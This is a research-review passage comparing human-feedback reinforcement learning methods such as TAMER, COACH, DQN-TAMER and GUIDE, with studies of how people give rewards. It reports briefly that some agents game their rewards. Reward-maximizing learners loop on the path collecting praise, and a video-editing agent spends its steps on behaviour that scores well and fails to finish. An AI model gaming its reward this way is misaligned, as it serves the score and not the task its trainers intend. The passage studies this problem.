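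*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that a score based only on the latest observation can miss earlier evidence that changes which action is best. Adding up step-by-step approval can also cause problems, as *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found with a video-editing agent. When rewards for good individual steps kept a fixed weight in training, those rewards rose while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent was cut off before finishing in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the final result counted. The researchers suspect that it was using up its allowed steps on behaviour that scored well, much like a positive circuit. Phasing out the step rewards early in training largely fixed the problem.

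## Comparisons with algorithms that read the human signal differently

A TAMER agent stores each signal as a label for an action in a state. The label stays useful only if the trainer would still give roughly the same one later. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the assumption that people judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour, so the same action should get a different signal once the agent has improved. Their experiment with the virtual dog supports this assumption, because people rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

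### What COACH does with a signal

COACH keeps a policy that gives each action a probability, and a signal f changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make it more likely. A positive signal makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. COACH never compares f with an earlier prediction, so even a weak reward makes the action more likely.

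From an existing theorem, MacGlashan and colleagues derive that this rule converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) if each signal equals the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.6 and 1:

| Action | Signal if the agent usually takes the poor action | Signal if the agent usually takes the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (0) | 0 | −1 |
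| Passable (0.6) | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Best (1) | +1 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that these numbers match three habits of good animal trainers, who give more praise for a bigger improvement, praise a passable action only until the animal can do better, and gradually stop praising a good action once it is routine.

### How fading praise can undo a good action

Suppose a TAMER agent has learned from the signals in the middle column, so it predicts 0, 0.6 and 1 and always takes the best action. If the trainer stops responding, an agent that ignores silence keeps its predictions and continues to take the best action. Suppose the trainer instead gives weak praise of +0.2 each time. With a step size of 0.2 and a separate prediction for each action, the prediction for the best action falls from 1 to 0.84, 0.71, 0.61 and then 0.53. After the fourth reward it is below 0.6, so the agent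 switches to the passable action.

The trainer, who now expects better, gives a reward of −0.4. The prediction for the passable action drops to 0.4, and the agent goes back to the best action. If the trainer keeps giving rewards this way, the agent returns to the passable action twice more and then stays with the best one, because the prediction for the best action never falls below 0.2 and the prediction for the passable action has dropped to 0.11. The damage is therefore temporary if the trainer keeps watching, but if they leave just after the fourth weak reward, the agent keeps taking the passable action.

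The agent chooses wrongly because it compares labels given at different times. The trainer labeled the best action recently, but labeled the passable action earlier, when they expected very little.

### COACH against TAMER in simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two algorithms, along with Q-learning, on a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one side, and the agent had to go around the six forbidden squares between them. The researchers programmed three trainers. The "task" trainer sent +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise. The "action" trainer also sent +1 for every move that matched a best route. The "improvement" trainer sent the exact advantage over the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and trainer 99 times.

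| Trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable once signals also reached earlier actions |
| Action | Failed because of positive circuits | Best, by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the trainer that matched its assumption, so a designer can't use these results to choose an algorithm without evidence about how people actually give signals.

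Another problem with this comparison is its TAMER agent, whose update the paper gives as α × f, without subtracting the current prediction. An agent with that rule adds up signals instead of predicting them, so weak praise can only raise the total. If the researchers ran the formula as printed, the failures with the improvement trainer can't be the kind of unlearning in the worked case. The total can still mislead the agent, because an action praised heavily early on keeps a high total until enough punishment cancels it. The agent also used a 20% exploration rate, whereas TAMER agents are normally greedy.

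### COACH against TAMER on a robot

The robot test used a proper version of TAMER, which shared each signal among the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers tried to teach it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, using buttons worth +1, +4 and −1. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, and failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

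In one of these, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach and turn away from the ball, then to do the same with the cylinder. By the end of the second lesson, TAMER had forgotten some of the first, and the robot drifted off course on its way to the ball. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER tended to forget in all five cases, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback.

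The other failure has a different cause. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reward the whole trip. COACH can learn from this because it keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of past actions in which older ones count for less. For the +4 button, an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70% of its original weight, while for the other buttons an action from one second earlier had about a fifth. TAMER gave no credit to actions more than 0.8 seconds old, so it could not reward a long trip, whatever the trainer meant by the signal. The range of TAMER's credit was therefore too short for this way of teaching, but the failure is not evidence about whether signals are stable labels.

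The forgetting is relevant to that question, but the trainer was not typical. The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave less praise over time, which COACH allows and TAMER does not. Someone used to training TAMER agents might have kept rewarding good actions as much as before, and the paper doesn't test this. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated sessions.

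Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally with feedback about rewards, the right policy or advantages, even though COACH was designed for advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges with all three types.

### How much can TAMER's own design absorb?

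The 2009 TAMER algorithm makes no update when the human signal h is zero, which protects the agent from a trainer who stops responding. This contradicts MacGlashan and colleagues' statement that TAMER "does not treat zero reward as special". Versions that spread the signal over recent time steps and count silence as zero are more exposed. Skipping updates during silence doesn't protect against weak praise, however.

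Weakening praise by pressing a single reward key less often won't lower a Deep TAMER agent's prediction of human reward, but an agent that adds up presses or learns from a slider can lower its prediction when praise weakens.

Favouring recent signals helps only partly, because it updates the labels only for the actions the agent is currently taking. The alternatives keep their old labels until the agent tries them again. In the worked example, a larger step size would have caused the first relapse sooner, but it would also have made the correction stronger.

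The best defence of TAMER is that it needs only the ranking of the actions in each state, which stays the same as long as the trainer judges them all against the same standard. Policy-dependent signals therefore cause problems only when that standard changes between labels. In a short session, or in a task the agent learns almost at once, the standard may not change enough to matter.

COACH avoids old labels by using each signal immediately and then discarding it, which is wasteful when signals are scarce. Arumugam and colleagues gave COACH a replay buffer, which stores old signals for reuse. They corrected for the change in policy by weighting each stored action by how likely the agent is to take it now compared with when it acted. This adjusts for how often the agent takes the action, but the trainer's signal still reflects a comparison with the agent's old behaviour. Reusing signals therefore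 causes some of the same problem in COACH as in TAMER.

### Do people reward an agent or inform it?

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested a more basic question. A teacher might use rewards as *reinforcement*, meaning something for the learner to collect, or as *communication*, meaning a message that an action is right or wrong. The two can look the same when the task is a single action. They come apart when the learner can walk in a loop, since a teacher who intends the rewards to be collected should avoid positive circuits, while one who is sending messages has no reason to. (Ho and Littman also worked on COACH, so the two lines of evidence don't come from wholly separate groups.)

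Participants taught a virtual dog to cross a garden of nine tiles. To reach the house, the dog had to make four moves, up one side and along the top, without stepping on the four flowerbed tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 different dogs, each making a single move. They responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of punishment and reward they thought a dog would accept, so the researchers could look for circuits without having to decide how much a treat is worth relative to a scolding.

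By that measure, 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive circuit. On a scale from −1 to 1 per move, walking most of the path and then returning to the start through the flowerbed earned an average total of +1.20. The result didn't depend on the mixture of physical and verbal signals. When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, created a circuit, as did 35 of the 40 who used only praise and scolding.

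People might stop giving loops a net positive reward once they teach a single dog over time. In a second set of experiments, the dog followed a script in which it gradually improved. Among 37 people who saw it perform perfectly for two days, the same loop still earned a total of +0.67. Among 41 who saw seven perfect days, the loop earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Their reward for a correct step along the way fell by about 0.05 a day, but was still about 0.4 on the twelfth day.

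That last result falls between what TAMER and COACH assume. TAMER's stable label would have stayed the same, while COACH's exact advantage would have reached zero once the dog always took the right step. People did notice how good the learner was, as COACH requires. In the shorter experiment, their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. But they kept giving weak praise to a dog that had nothing left to learn, which can make a TAMER agent unlearn.

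### When the learner exploits the reward

In the third set, the learners actually responded to the signals. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with a virtual child. In each study, four of the six learning algorithms tried to maximize reward, while the other two treated a signal as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. All six learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at getting the two that inferred a policy to the goal. The reward-maximizing learners tended to go back and forth on the path, collecting praise.

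People did not respond by praising the correct steps less. In one of the studies, they gave slightly more reward to the learners that were better at planning how to exploit it. This need not conflict with Knox and Stone's maze, where most people training far-sighted agents gave mostly negative reward. The maze figures cover all the agent's behaviour, and an agent that keeps making bad moves will attract more punishment even from someone who hasn't changed how they teach. Ho and colleagues compared rewards for the same correct steps, which is a better test of whether people adapt. At least one trainer in the maze clearly did adapt, after noticing that only punishment worked.

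Interpreting feedback as communication supports treating signals as labels, as TAMER does, rather than adding them up. It doesn't settle whether the labels are stable, because a message can also mean "better than last time". None of the learners used TAMER. Those that interpreted feedback as messages considered every policy the teacher might want and updated the probability of each. Under that method, a weak reward is still evidence that the action was right, so it can't have the effect it had in the worked case. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two earlier algorithms of this kind, SABL and Policy Shaping. SABL also estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, so it can allow for trainers who rarely give either. Like TAMER, both algorithms assume that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy.

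The first experiment also suggests a problem for TAMER. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their pattern of signals. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which is what a myopic agent needs. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. If forward and backward steps earn the same label, a greedy agent has no basis for choosing the forward one. The remaining eight people fell into several smaller groups. So even people who use the signals to communicate may be labelling where the learner is allowed to be, not which action it should take.

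### Delayed, missing and wrong signals

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa and colleagues) tests a different weakness of human reward, which may arrive late or infrequently, or may stop. Its agent learns a TAMER-style model of human reward and, separately, the action values for the environmental reward. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on human reward shrinks at every step. The researchers compared it with Deep TAMER, which uses human reward alone, in an 8-by-8 maze and in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger.

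The trainer was a program that sent +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. Its signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1, but the agents assumed all three delays were equally likely. The researchers also varied how often the program responded, and in some tests they stopped its feedback after 30 episodes. They averaged 30 runs for each result, leaving out the extremes.

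Less frequent feedback made every agent that used it worse, and *DQN-TAMER* describes Deep TAMER's result as particularly poor. When the feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while the combined agent went on learning from the environmental reward. This follows from the design, since a TAMER agent learns only from its trainer's feedback. This dependence is a serious drawback only if the trainer leaves before the agent is good enough.

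The simulated trainer may also have made Deep TAMER look worse than it is. It measured distance to the target as if there were no walls, although both games have them, so it punished the agent for taking a correct route that first led away from the target. A TAMER agent that learned these signals perfectly could go back and forth in front of a wall, while the combined agent could learn the detour from the environmental reward. Most people would see the wall and reward the detour.

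The researchers got wrong signals from a demonstration rather than by simulating them. A small robot car learned its way through a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. Software read a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car learned anyway, but the paper reports only the combined agent here, so we can't tell how TAMER alone would have done. If such errors were random, a true +1 would average 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 and a true −1 would average −0.7. The actions would still rank in the same order, and a TAMER agent would mainly need more signals. Errors concentrated in certain situations could reverse the order.

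### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

The largest comparison with live trainers is GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Bowling and two maze games. *Pref-GUIDE* reused the signals recorded in that experiment, so both papers rely on the same group of trainers.

| | GUIDE | Pref-GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 50 | The same 50, from recordings |
| Minutes of live feedback, Bowling | 10 | 5 |
| Minutes of live feedback, mazes | 10 | 10 |
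| Further training without the trainer | 10 minutes | 15 minutes (Bowling), 50 minutes (mazes) |
| Includes Deep TAMER | Yes, rebuilt for continuous actions | No |

The papers give different lengths for the Bowling sessions. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a trainer, and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. The papers show most scores only as curves.

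GUIDE's results are less awkward for the communication reading than they first appear. GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to the environmental reward at each step and maximizes the total with γ = 0.99, which ought to invite positive circuits. But in the mazes the environmental reward is −1 for every step and +10 for success, and the trainer's rating can't go above 1. If Zhang and colleagues added the numbers as they describe, no step before the goal can have a total above zero, so a positive circuit is impossible. A game of Bowling always lasts ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it. GUIDE therefore shows that adding up human ratings can work when the rest of the task rules out loops, but not that it would work with human reward alone, the setting for which Knox and Stone designed TAMER.

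Individual trainers made a large difference. Agents did better with the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, especially mental rotation and fitting shapes together. (Zhang and colleagues give the correlation between test ranking and agent performance as 7.522, which must be a misprint, since a correlation can't exceed 1.)

*Pref-GUIDE* checked the recordings for changes in trainers' standards by comparing moments at least 100 steps apart that looked nearly the same. The same trainer had often rated them very differently, and this was clearer in the mazes than in Bowling. These comparisons can't distinguish rising standards from carelessness, and two similar views of a maze may call for different moves if the trainer remembers what the agent has already explored.

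*Pref-GUIDE* gives better evidence because it tests the remedy. It turns ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons, and treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. If a trainer becomes stricter and gives everything 0.4 less, comparisons within any five seconds stay the same, but the labels in a TAMER model would all be out of date. When the researchers drew comparisons from the whole session instead, the agents did worse, which suggests that ratings far apart in time aren't comparable.

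With the 15 highest-scoring trainers, this method beat GUIDE's approach of predicting the ratings themselves to continue training after the trainer had left. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. A version that decided each comparison by a vote among the reward models of all 50 trainers did best throughout, and in both mazes it beat a reward function designed by experts. Voting can cancel out one person's mistakes, but it needs 50 people to train on the same task, and it would erase differences in what they want.

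Learning from comparisons might suit TAMER well. Comparisons determine a reward function only up to an added constant, which does not change the action a greedy agent chooses. *Pref-GUIDE* used its reward models only to train far-sighted agents, so whether a greedy agent would benefit remains untested.

### What simulated trainers leave out

A simulated trainer lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can make the same trainer respond half as often, or flip a known share of its signals, and repeat the experiment dozens of times. With live trainers, differences between people can easily be larger than differences between algorithms. Simulation is also the only way to give an algorithm exactly the signals its theory requires. For example, MacGlashan and colleagues' improvement trainer calculated each advantage from the agent's probabilities, which no person can see.

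But a simulation includes a trainer's fatigue, boredom or rising standards only if someone programs them in, and the programmer then has to decide how fast they develop. Data from live trainers don't yet show how fast that should be. In the experiments with the improving dog, for example, boredom and higher expectations could both have made the praise fade.

Ho and colleagues provide the clearest example of simulated and human trainers differing, because they tested both with the same learners in the same garden. For each learner, they simulated 1,000 teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backward or into the flowerbed. These teachers eventually taught the whole task to every learner, including the four that maximized reward. The 180 people in each study could have used the same strategy, but most kept praising the steps along the way.

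TAMER can also do better with live trainers than in simulation. Infrequent signals badly hurt Deep TAMER in the simulated maze, but live trainers trained it successfully on Bowling with about one signal every 25 steps. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Bowling's wide delay window spread each signal over many actions. Still, people choose when to respond, and they may save their signals for important moments. The program in *DQN-TAMER* dropped its signals at random, regardless of how important each turn was.
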